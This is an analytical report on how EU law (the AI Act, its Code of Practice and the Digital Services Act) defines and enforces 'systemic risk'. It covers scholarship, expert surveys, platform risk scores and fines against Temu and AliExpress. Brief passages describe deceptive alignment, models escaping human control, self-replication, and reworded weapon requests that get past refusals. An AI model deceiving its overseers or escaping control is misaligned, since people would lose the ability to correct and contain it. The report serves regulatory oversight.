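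Whether a newer model's hallucinations pose more risk than an older model's can depend on whether one counts errors or the times people are misled. Hacker and colleagues cite Chelli and colleagues (2024), who found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4, both now old models. Hacker and colleagues add that a more advanced model's errors may sound more convincing. If people acted on one in ten of GPT-3.5's errors and one in five of GPT-4's, then in 1,000 answers GPT-3.5 would mislead people 40 times and GPT-4 would mislead them 58 times, despite making fewer errors. Whether the risk is "specific" could then depend on how users behave, which a developer can't learn from a benchmark.

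In a September 2025 draft, Hacker and colleagues also gave misuse for terrorism and cybersecurity threats as examples. The test of degree supports including both under the AI Act if frontier models give attackers significantly more help than older ones. The Code makes weapons and cyber offence mandatory risks anyway. Under the Digital Services Act, both could count as threats to public security, but only if they came from the design or use of a very large platform.

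Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, because it neither requires an impact on the market nor limits systemic risk to the most advanced technology. Under the AI Act, a model could lose its systemic-risk status when better models appear, even if people used it exactly as before and it remained just as dangerous. These are real advantages of the Digital Services Act, but the conclusion also depends on the choice of examples. The conference version of the paper leaves out weapons and cyberattacks, where the AI Act and its Code are clearest.

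A law can also identify a risk without covering the companies that cause it. In the hiring case, the AI Act is the only one of the two laws that can apply to the model's developer.

Hacker and colleagues want lawmakers to amend the AI Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the rules on which models the Act covers. Lawmakers could still limit the duties to the most advanced models, for instance to spare small companies, without implying that only those models are dangerous. Their proposal resembles the interpretation in the legislators' letter of March 2025. But if this separation requires an amendment, the letter was probably better as a recommendation for changing the law than as a description of the current law.

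### Uncertainty written into law

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that lawmakers did not know what they wanted to define as "systemic risk", in which case a clearer definition would not help. In his account, the term stands in for their ignorance of what general-purpose AI models might do, and the AI Act makes that ignorance a permanent part of the law.

Regulators must judge a new model's capabilities against those of earlier models, and the Commission can change the compute threshold. Carey argues that these rules postpone a decision about dangerous AI while appearing to make one. Companies know that the boundary may move, but not where or why.

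He compares this with EU fishing rules, an example he takes from King and Thornhill's book on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Lawmakers regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape and stocks could recover. Experts later questioned catching mainly the large fish, because those left to breed might not produce large offspring. The rule had turned a scientific belief into law before the science changed. Something similar could happen with training compute if small models overtake larger ones, as Kutterer expects.

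The example also supports keeping rules flexible, since a fixed rule on nets became a problem when scientists changed their minds. Carey recognises that detailed rules become outdated, while open rules leave companies unsure what they must do. His criticism that the threshold reveals nothing about particular risks is less fair, because the threshold only selects models.

Carey expects companies to concentrate on risks they can measure and model technically. Carey points to the third draft of the Code, which gave fundamental rights a lower status, a change the final version partly reversed. But harmful manipulation stayed on the mandatory list, though it is no easier to measure than risks to fundamental rights. A better explanation for the list may be the one Hugging Face suspected, that the chairs preferred risks large developers already worked on.

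Carey's argument about AI models and AI systems is stronger. A model does nothing until someone builds it into a system, such as a chatbot or an automated assistant. Yet the model's provider has the duties to assess systemic risk, while a company that builds a system on the model may have only transparency duties unless the use is high-risk. If a firm connects a capable model to its email, payments and servers, the firm decides how much access the model gets. That decision could determine whether a loss of control does any damage, but the AI Act does not require the firm to assess that systemic risk. Carey accepts that extending the duties to such firms could overburden small businesses.

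### The constitutional objection

The law leaves much open, so others must decide what it means in practice. I-CONnect's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* describes companies and the Commission as joint "systemic risk managers" who must interpret politically contested and legally undefined values. The objection is that some of these decisions belong to Parliament and Council.

The EU doctrine on delegating powers comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). An Italian steel company challenged its bill under a scheme for sharing the cost of scrap iron, which the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run. The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to balance competing aims, because that would transfer responsibility for the policy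 itself.

Later judgments developed the idea. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court annulled rules on the surveillance of sea borders because they let border guards interfere with fundamental rights to an extent that only the legislature could authorise. In *Short Selling* (2014), Britain challenged an EU agency's power to restrict certain bets on falling share prices. The Court upheld the power because the law set precise conditions for its use. Both sides can therefore cite *Short Selling*, because it confirms that discretion must have limits but also shows that the Court can accept considerable powers outside the legislature.

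On this view, the vaguest parts of the Digital Services Act are the most vulnerable. Suppose lawful but misleading posts about a vaccine spread on a video platform before an election. The company could remove them, recommend them less often, label them or leave them alone. Each choice balances free expression, public health and the election differently, and the Act does not specify which is right. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* reports a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main systemic risks. Article 34 does not name disinformation, so its inclusion in the category rests on interpretation.

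The objection applies less directly to AI developers, because they mostly change their own models and do not police what users post. But they also make political choices, such as how much legitimate research to give up for safety. A model that refuses all detailed questions about viruses may make an attack less likely, but it also makes that research harder. Someone must also decide what chance of a disaster is acceptable, and the Code leaves that decision largely to the company that wants to release the model.

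A company could reply that designing its own product is not an exercise of public power, so there is nothing to delegate. Palumbo answers that the law now requires companies to weigh these interests, so their decisions no longer rest only on private choice. This argument is more persuasive for platforms that restrict other people's speech than for developers that retrain a model. He leaves the application of *Meroni* to further research, and no EU court has ruled that either systemic-risk regime delegates too much power.

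### The defence of open rules

Supporters of open rules can point to the AI Act's history, since a closed list written in 2021, before ChatGPT, would probably have missed much of what lawmakers later wanted to control. EU courts have also accepted open-ended wording where a law has to keep up with changing circumstances.

The discretion also has limits. Companies must choose proportionate measures, and the Commission can investigate and fine them, though they can challenge its decisions in court. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) describes the assessments under the Digital Services Act as part of a "virtuous loop" for dealing with the societal harms of content moderation. The yearly cycle could support such a loop, because auditors and researchers can criticise a report that overlooks a danger, and the company can correct the next one. This protection is weaker under the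 Code for AI models, which requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Yearly correction also suits discrimination better than catastrophe, because a company that loses control of a model may not be able to correct its mistake.

Supervision doesn't fully answer the constitutional objection, because the Commission is not the legislature either. If it tells a platform how to balance free speech against public health, the political choice has only moved from a company to an executive body. Palumbo reports a narrower solution from the law professor Martin Husovec, who argues that Articles 34 and 35 do not let the Commission require new restrictions on particular kinds of lawful content. A platform might then have to slow the spread of all viral posts but not remove lawful claims about vaccines. Palumbo doubts that the line is always so clear, since measures against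 disinformation will usually affect some content more than other content.

Parliament and Council could also make more of the choices themselves without listing every risk. For example, they could require every developer of a model in the stricter tier to test for discrimination, and let experts choose the tests. This would keep the rules flexible where technical knowledge matters most, and companies would no longer make a political decision. The same approach would work for loss of control, which developers must currently address only under a voluntary code.

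### Rights as quantities of risk

Even a legislature with full authority would face a philosophical problem in treating threats to fundamental rights as risks to be managed. A right normally protects each person, so an employer who rejects someone because of her ethnicity can't defend the decision by showing that he treated 99 others fairly. Risk management, however, works with probabilities and totals, and usually leaves some risk that a company accepts.

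The total number of people harmed doesn't show whether the harm falls unequally on one group, which is what makes discrimination wrong. Suppose one version of a hiring model wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants, spread evenly over the population, and another wrongly rejects 900, all of them Roma. A company that counts only victims would choose the second because it makes fewer errors, even though it is worse by the standard of equal treatment. Palumbo suggests assessing systemic risks to rights on the basis of distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares out opportunities and risks. A company that did this would have to consider who bears the errors as well as how many there are.

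But individual claims also miss many harms. Suppose a biased model rejects 100 applicants from a minority, 95 of whom would have been rejected anyway. The bias kept the other five from getting an interview, but each applicant has only a 5% chance of being one of the five, so none can easily prove that she was. EU equality law can shift the burden of proof to the employer, but an applicant first needs facts that suggest discrimination, and she may know only that she was rejected. A developer can find the bias by comparing scores across thousands of CVs, without any victim having to prove her case.

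Human rights law also imposes preventive duties. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to take reasonable steps when they know of a real and immediate threat to an identified person's life. Systemic-risk rules extend this approach by placing duties on companies and protecting people nobody can identify beforehand. This is especially valuable for loss of control over AI, where individual claims would come too late.

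The harm to rights therefore comes mainly from letting a risk assessment replace the individual right. If a developer finds a small gap between groups in CV scores and calls it acceptable, a rejected applicant should still be able to sue an employer who used those scores. The AI Act doesn't take that claim away, but a court or regulator might be tempted to treat the developer's compliance as evidence that the tool was fair. An acceptable level of systemic risk can sensibly guide where a company works first, but it can't make the remaining discrimination lawful.

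## What literature reviews and expert surveys count as systemic

Two studies led by Risto Uuk appeared in late 2024, while the chairs were still drafting the Code of Practice. One reviewed the academic literature on systemic risks from AI, and the other surveyed experts on how to reduce them. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute and at KU Leuven in Belgium.

### Thirteen categories from 86 documents

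*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews literature found by searching three databases for English-language texts that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" or "societal impact". The search returned 1,781 documents, 1,452 of them unique. Three researchers screened those 1,452, checked 112 more closely and kept 86.

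They drew up 13 categories of systemic risk from these documents: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. "Control" covers loss of control, and "warfare" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is separate from fundamental rights, although non-discrimination is a right in the EU Charter. Concentration of power also has its own category, although none of the first three drafts of the Code listed it as a risk.

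Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of systemic risk, meaning factors that contribute to harm. Biased training data and "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people depend on a few dominant models, closely match the hiring case. Other sources, such as deceptive alignment, could lead to loss of control. In deceptive alignment, a model appears aligned with human goals during development but behaves dangerously once people use it.

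The method made it likely that both concerns would appear. The researchers started from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, took some of their search terms from the Act, and guided their categories with its examples, which already included discrimination and problems of control. They also simplified the definition to large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, so they did not test whether each risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, the condition that participants disagreed about when drafting the Code. Much of the literature would not have allowed that test anyway, because the search covered AI in general and some of the documents date from 2014 and 2015.

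The search terms also favoured work on catastrophic harm, because they included "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" but not "bias", "discrimination" or "human rights". A study of biased hiring software would have appeared only if it also used a phrase such as "societal harm". Of the 86 titles, 19 refer to catastrophic or existential dangers, and only two refer to bias, fairness or fundamental rights. Titles are a rough guide to content, but the review is clearly a poor measure of how much academic attention each concern receives. Its tables list the categories alphabetically and do not show how many documents discuss each one. The researchers did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible.

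The researchers concluded that systemic risks usually build up gradually from several causes, more like climate change than a sudden event. They based this on a rapid first reading of the documents, which they planned to follow with more thorough coding. By the review's description, biased CV scores are a typical systemic risk and an escape that unfolds within hours is an unusual one. In December 2024, the chairs of the Code instead emphasised harm that happens fast.

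### What 76 experts thought would work

For the survey, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 experts, of whom 76 completed it. Two of Uuk's co-authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI, KU Leuven and Stanford University. The respondents rated 27 safety measures against four groups of risk based on the AI Act:

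- disruption of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks
- harm to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious risks to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

Loss of control was not one of the risk groups, even though Recital 110 mentions it and AI safety specialists were the largest group of respondents. The survey can therefore compare discrimination with weapons, but not with loss of control.

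The table shows the lowest and highest share of respondents who agreed that a measure would effectively reduce each of the four risks.

| Measure | Agreement across the four risks | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 21 |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | 16 |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | 9 |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% | 20 |
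| Outside audit before release | 62–87% | 25 |
| Risk-focused management, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | 20 |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% | 27 |
| Filtering of what users enter and what the model produces | 51–84% | 33 |

Support for whistleblower protection was similar for every risk, but support for filtering varied greatly. The written comments suggest that bias was often the harder problem. Some respondents thought outside auditors might struggle to find bias or slowly developing risks, and that emergency drills were better suited to sudden dangers. Only 24 people commented on feasibility, so the evidence is thin, but the reasoning makes sense. A filter that can recognise instructions for making nerve gas cannot recognise discrimination in a single CV score of 68, because the discrimination shows only in comparison with the 70 that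 the same applicant would have received under another name.

Even so, each of the top five measures in the table had at least 62% support for every risk. A regulator could use them for both concerns, although auditors would need different tests for each.

These results depend heavily on whom the researchers invited. Their percentages imply that they invited about 108 specialists in AI safety, of whom 29 took part, and about 51 in discrimination and bias, of whom 14 took part. About 27% of each group responded, so the imbalance came from the invitations. Because everyone rated every risk, about four-fifths of the people who rated measures against discrimination specialised in something else. Industry was also underrepresented, receiving 17% of the invitations but giving only 8% of the responses.

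Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions are generous for a voluntary code. The answers show which measures experts thought could work under good conditions, but they are not endorsements because the survey did not fully consider costs.

The survey also involved people who worked on the Code. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, was one of the 57 respondents who agreed to be named. Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair, reviewed the paper. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author, also worked on the Code, though the paper states that the survey began earlier and was unrelated. Agreement between the survey and the Code is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if separate groups had produced them, though these connections do not show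 that anyone influenced the results.

### Bias from reach, danger from capability

Official research has since looked more closely at how the two concerns differ. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, managed a pool of 15 outside experts in close cooperation with the AI Office. The European Commission (2025) announced six resulting studies that October, which do not represent its official position. They mainly address which models belong in the stricter tier. For example, the study on high-impact capabilities in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to rank models by general ability, regardless of the harm they might do.

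Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, distinguish between risks from a model's reach and risks from frontier capabilities. In their account, the risks from reach are mostly biases and do not require an especially advanced model. A chatbot might give slightly slanted answers about politics or repeat gender stereotypes in stories, which matters little in one conversation but could change public attitudes over millions of them.

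They expect such risks to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but think they are "almost certainly materialising right now". They find no consensus on how likely or severe the dangers from frontier capabilities are, and conclude that the two kinds of risk must be detected and mitigated differently. On this account, bias can be systemic because many people use the model, even without proof that advanced models are more biased than simple ones.

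Yet Röttger and colleagues' measure of reach would probably miss the hiring case, because it counts the recruiters who interact with a model directly but not the applicants it helps to judge. If each of the thousand vendors had 50 recruiters as users, the model would have 50,000 users, even though it helped to judge two million applicants a year. Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach might become relevant only at millions of users. The thousand vendors would also fall well short of the 10,000 registered business users at which Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes a high market impact. The researchers left out indirect exposure because almost every internet user encounters AI output somewhere, but discrimination often harms people who never use the model.

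Röttger and colleagues found that the third draft of the Code treated risks from reach as secondary, although most of its duties were general enough to cover them. They do not say how much weight the law should give to reach. Giving it more weight would put duties on more companies and require regulators to have expertise in both kinds of risk. It could also be controversial in countries where people regard bias as a political issue.

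Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, takes his categories from the four mandatory risks in the Code's third draft, so his study does not independently support that list. He describes tests for cyber offence as fairly mature, but tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control as still at an early stage. He also observes that the Code puts less weight on problems such as bias than most traditional AI safety research does. Ease of measurement therefore does not explain why the mandatory list included loss of control but not discrimination.

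His example of a test for loss of control also shows how indirect the evidence can be. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete on its own, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This measures ability rather than control, since a model that could complete a week's work alone could still shut down when told to.

### Comparing 24 risks on one scale

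Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put risks to rights and catastrophic risks on a single severity scale. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which they could read each other's reasons and change their ratings between rounds. The corresponding author works at the University of Queensland, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study.

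A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, caused losses of more than $100 billion, or led to the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts gave the highest severity ratings to dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5% if organisations and governments took no additional measures.

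Neither discrimination nor AI systems that pursue unintended goals were among these five. In a second scenario, with practical safeguards in place, the experts gave every risk a chance of catastrophe above 5%, but only five risks a chance above 10%. Discrimination and unintended goals were again not among the five, so their chances must be between 5% and 10%.

This is weak evidence that discrimination and loss of control are similarly dangerous. The category of dangerous capabilities includes deception and self-replication, so it covers much of what the Code calls loss of control. The scale also treats very different losses as equal. If biased hiring cost six million people $20,000 each in pay, the scale would put the $120 billion total in the same top level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that the percentages summarise beliefs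 rather than measured frequencies.

The panel also overlapped with the 2024 survey, so the two surveys are not entirely separate samples of expert opinion. At least eight of the 2024 survey's named respondents, including Ziosi, co-wrote the new study, and many of the study's co-authors served on its panel.

### A list more than a single field

| Study | Discrimination | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
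|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues, review | Separate category | Separate category | Separate category |
| Uuk and colleagues, survey | One of four groups | Not included | Not included |
| Röttger and colleagues | Risk from reach | Risk from frontier capabilities | Not included |
| Vanschoren | Source of risk | One of four main risks | Not included |
| Saeri and colleagues | One of 24 risks | Divided between unintended goals and dangerous capabilities | One of 24 risks, in the top five |

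Experts mostly list harm to fundamental rights and catastrophic AI harm as separate categories of risk, often with different tests and remedies. They accept that both can occur on a large scale, but the studies do not show a shared theory of why both are systemic. The studies do show some agreement on oversight measures, such as incident reports and outside audits.

Some researchers also use "systemic" for only part of the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread deployment across society and the economy, though it allows for overlap. Under this scheme, a biological attack would mainly be misuse and an escaped model would mainly be a malfunction. The Code calls both risks systemic, even though Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and helped write the Code. *Governing General Purpose AI*, a 2023 report from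 the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, had already sorted nine risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. A survey that asked experts about "systemic risks" without defining the term could therefore get answers about quite different dangers.

The AI Act's Scientific Panel could provide a more official view of which risks count as systemic, but it does not appear to have published its own classification yet. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members in June. Their experience ranges from frontier AI to societal impact. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

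## What platforms' risk reports show under the Digital Services Act

Very large platforms have had to assess systemic risks since 2023 and published their first reports in November 2024. No other companies have assessed systemic risks to fundamental rights under EU law for as long. Developers of the most capable AI models now have a similar task, so the platforms' record gives a rough idea of how those developers may handle theirs.

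### How platforms score a risk

*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, by Ann-Kathrin Watolla of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, examines reports by seven social media companies. It finds that very few platforms define systemic risk, and that those that do mostly repeat the law. Jóźwiak's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* reports that researchers and civil society experts had reached a similar conclusion at a workshop in March 2025. They found that platforms started from the four groups of risk in Article 34 but assessed them with inconsistent methods.

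X wrote in its report that "bad actors" can misuse its service just as they misuse other social media. Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility from the company to its users, although Article 34 also covers risks from a service's design. But X was right that one campaign can run on several platforms at once. Jóźwiak notes that none of the companies assessed risks across platforms, so each may have seen only its own part of such a campaign.

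Most of the seven companies rate a risk twice, once before any safeguards (inherent risk) and once after them (residual risk). Watolla shows that their scales differ. Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google uses no scale. A severity of 3 is therefore the top rating at Snapchat but the middle one at TikTok.

The companies also disagree about what makes a harm severe. TikTok considers how many people it affects, who they are, what kind of harm they suffer, and whether it reaches beyond individuals to society. X and Google consider whether the harm can be remedied. This resembles the human rights method discussed at Sullivan and Pielemeier's 2023 workshop, which ranks threats to rights by their scope, their severity and how far they can be remedied. TikTok and Meta do not list remedy as a separate criterion, which gives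 them less reason to rate irreversible harms above reversible ones.

### Facebook's scores for hate speech

Meta's reports show how a company gets from a risk to a score. These are its ratings for three kinds of illegal content, as Watolla gives them:

| Risk | Facebook, before safeguards | Facebook, after | Instagram, before safeguards | Instagram, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
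| Hate speech | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Hate speech comes under illegal content, but it also threatens the right to non-discrimination. Meta considers likelihood as well as severity, which it judges by the scope of the harm, its nature and the people affected. It placed hate speech on Facebook in tier 4 before accounting for its safeguards and in tier 2 after. It did not rate severity and probability separately, so readers cannot tell whether Meta thinks its safeguards make hate speech rarer, less harmful or both. Pinterest disclosed both ratings for illegal content. It rated the probability "possible" (2 out of 4) and the severity "significant" (3 out of 4), which made the risk medium before safeguards and low after them.

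After accounting for its safeguards, Meta puts all three risks on Facebook in tier 2, so child sexual abuse material has the same rating as intellectual property infringement. That could be defensible if child sexual abuse material is now very rare and infringement is still common. But the rating no longer helps anyone decide which problem needs more work, and it depends on Meta's opinion of its own safeguards.

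A lower score for hate speech can also hide damage to another right. Suppose a Meta filter removes 200,000 hateful posts a month and 10,000 lawful ones by mistake. Meta makes it stricter, and it now removes 230,000 hateful posts and 40,000 lawful ones. The score for hate speech improves, but the filter removes four times as many lawful posts. To see both effects, a reader would have to compare that score with an assessment of freedom of expression that counted the mistaken removals.

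Companies can also fill the rights category with crimes that users commit against each other. Under fundamental rights, Snapchat and X list harassment, stalking, human trafficking and encouraging suicide. These crimes do violate people's rights, but the harder question for a company is how its own decisions harm rights, for example when it deletes a journalist's post or its algorithm shows job advertisements mainly to men.

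### Auditors and the Board's yearly overview

Independent auditors are supposed to catch weak assessments. A month after receiving an audit report, a company must publish the steps it has taken on the auditor's recommendations. Jóźwiak describes the audit market as concentrated and lists auditors among those whose interpretation could define systemic risk. If a few firms audit most platforms and all accept the same narrow reading, that reading could become normal practice before a court considers it.

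The European Board for Digital Services publishes its yearly overview with the Commission. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* describes the first, from November 2025, as a 48-page report based on the platforms' data that found their risk management generally effective. Watolla criticises the report for not linking specific claims to specific sources, and for listing safeguards without assessing whether they work.

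She also argues, probably from a misreading, that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised, not foreseeable ones. The Board wrote that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". In the second overview, this sentence follows a distinction between a risk of harm and actual harm, so the Board most likely meant that the risks it listed had not necessarily hurt anyone. But her broader complaint is fair, because the overview mainly collects what companies and campaigners already report.

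The second overview, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), covers 23 platforms and two search engines from February 2025 to February 2026. It includes some risks that companies missed but that several independent experts and civil society groups confirmed. The Board still does not rank the risks, call any safeguard good practice or judge whether a company obeyed the law.

The Board's report has about eleven pages on illegal content and about eight on fundamental rights. Non-discrimination gets roughly one page, while the protection of children has a special section in the introduction and its own part of the main chapter. The Board treats generative AI mainly as something that worsens familiar harms, for example through sexual deepfakes and realistic fake reviews.

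None of the overview's headings refers to mass-casualty harm. The nearest entries are public security and the sale of illegal products, such as weapons, explosives and the chemicals used to make them. This focus is reasonable for a report on online shops and social networks, but it means the overview contains almost no evidence of how companies assess the risk of a catastrophe.

### The fines that rest on risk assessment

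The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned duties under Articles 25, 39 and 40 rather than systemic risk. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, explains that the fine was for misleading blue checkmarks, an inaccessible archive of advertisements and limits on researchers' access to data.

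On 28 May 2026, the Commission issued the first fine for a poor risk assessment, €200 million against the online marketplace Temu. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Mondaq's *European Commission Fines Temu €200 Million For Breaching The Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission considered this a particularly serious breach because the Act's other protections depend on the risk assessment.

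At the March 2025 workshop, some scholars expected fines for systemic risk to be difficult to defend in court with the data then available. *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the Commission collected its own data by having an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu. A very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic electrical safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a dangerous chemical or had parts that could choke a child. Temu called the €200 million fine disproportionate and said that it concerned the company's first risk assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems.

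On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million for failing to assess and mitigate risks properly. According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, AliExpress fell short under Article 34, on assessment, by not realistically comparing its number of moderators with their workload, overlooking how its recommendations and advertising promoted illegal products, and relying on a single measure of success. It fell short under Article 35, on mitigation, by leaving illegal products on sale for weeks after someone flagged them and letting penalised sellers keep trading. The Commission reduced the fine partly because the law was new. In Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026), AliExpress said the decision ignored its "sound risk management framework".

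A single measure can mislead. A hypothetical marketplace finds 10,000 illegal listings, removes 9,500 and reports a success rate of 95%. If sellers then repost 8,000 of them under slightly different names, shoppers can still buy from 8,500 illegal listings. The 95% figure is correct, but a regulator can learn little from it about the danger to shoppers.

The Commission has also published preliminary findings, which companies can answer before it makes a final decision. In February 2026 it criticised TikTok's endless feed of videos, which it thought could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). On 3 December the Commission criticised how Meta assesses and reduces the risk of scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital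 Services Act* states that users in the EU had seen such advertisements billions of times.

| Company | Stage | Subject | Risk assessment or mitigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Fine, December 2025 | Checkmarks, advertising archive, data access | Neither |
| TikTok | Preliminary findings, February 2026 | Addictive design | Treated as a systemic risk |
| Temu | Fine, May 2026 | Illegal products | Assessment |
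| AliExpress | Fine, July 2026 | Illegal products | Both |
| Temu | Preliminary findings, by late November 2026 | Illegal products | Mitigation |
| Meta | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | Scam advertisements | Both |

By early December the Commission had made preliminary findings in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Two of the fines, which account for €750 million of the €870 million total, are based on Articles 34 and 35. The duty to assess systemic risk is therefore enforceable, even though the law never defines "systemic risk".

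But neither fine was for failing to assess a threat to free expression, privacy or equality. Consumer protection is one of the rights in Article 34, so both cases concern rights to some extent. The cases were easier to prove because other EU laws already determine which chargers and toys are unsafe. If the Commission accused a platform of deleting too many lawful posts in Hungarian, it would first have to establish what number is excessive.

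EU courts have said more about who must assess systemic risks than about how to do it. The retailers Zalando and Amazon challenged their designation as very large platforms, and the EU's General Court dismissed both cases in 2025. In Amazon's case, the judges accepted that lawmakers could treat such large marketplaces as a possible source of systemic risk, including to fundamental rights. They did not have to decide when an assessment is inadequate, but a court hearing a challenge to the Temu or AliExpress fine would. Some participants at the 2025 workshop hoped that the Court of Justice would gradually clarify the concept of systemic risk. Others pointed out that the Court often leaves rights vague, and that judges usually decide whether someone has already violated a right, whereas risk assessments concern what could happen in the future.

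### What the record suggests for AI models

The developer of the hiring model could repeat Temu's mistake by summarising published research on bias in language models without comparing how its own model treats different CVs. That would not be enough if the Commission applied the same standard to AI models. A developer could also repeat AliExpress's mistake by counting how often its model refuses known requests for help with a weapon, without checking how often it answers the same requests when they are reworded.

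The AI Act also leaves the threshold for systemic risk unclear, and AI developers may ask for more guidance before they accept a penalty. X tried this argument without success. Alaphilippe (2026) reports in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission considered the Digital Services Act enforceable without further guidelines. That answer may be less convincing when no other law sets a standard. An electrical safety test can show that a charger is illegal, but no equivalent test exists for an acceptable gap between CV scores or number of escape attempts.

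The Commission supervises both regimes, so its habit of secrecy may also affect AI developers. It did not publish its decision against X and told Alaphilippe's organisation, EU DisinfoLab, that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision instead. When decisions stay secret, other companies have to infer from press releases what a good assessment would have contained.

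Platforms are much easier to check from outside than AI models, because regulators can see the content and buy the products. For the hiring model, investigators could test the vendors' tools with paired CVs, but they would still have to trace any bias to the shared model. Regulators have no such sample for loss of control. If the chance of an escape were one in 10,000 a year, 99.99% of years would pass without one, and if it were one in 100, 99% still would. Regulators can therefore learn almost nothing about which figure is right from a year without an escape.

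Enforcement was also slow. Consumer groups complained about Temu in May 2024, and the Commission fined it two years later. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted Temu's plan for a better assessment in October 2026 and gave it four months to produce an interim version. That version is due nearly three years after the complaint. Shoppers could buy unsafe chargers during that time, and such a slow correction would be of little use if an AI model had escaped human control.

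## What AI providers' safety frameworks cover

Unlike very large platforms, AI developers that sign the Code of Practice largely decide for themselves whether a threat to fundamental rights is systemic. Their Safety and Security Frameworks are the best public evidence of what they decided.

### Who signed, and which chapters

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed one chapter. Meta was not on the list. It had declined to sign in 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

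| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Pleias, LINAGORA, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Declined | Meta |

The list does not show how many of the 21 have commitments under the safety chapter. That chapter matters mainly to companies with models in the systemic-risk tier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of such models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that neither have nor plan such a model may still sign the chapter.

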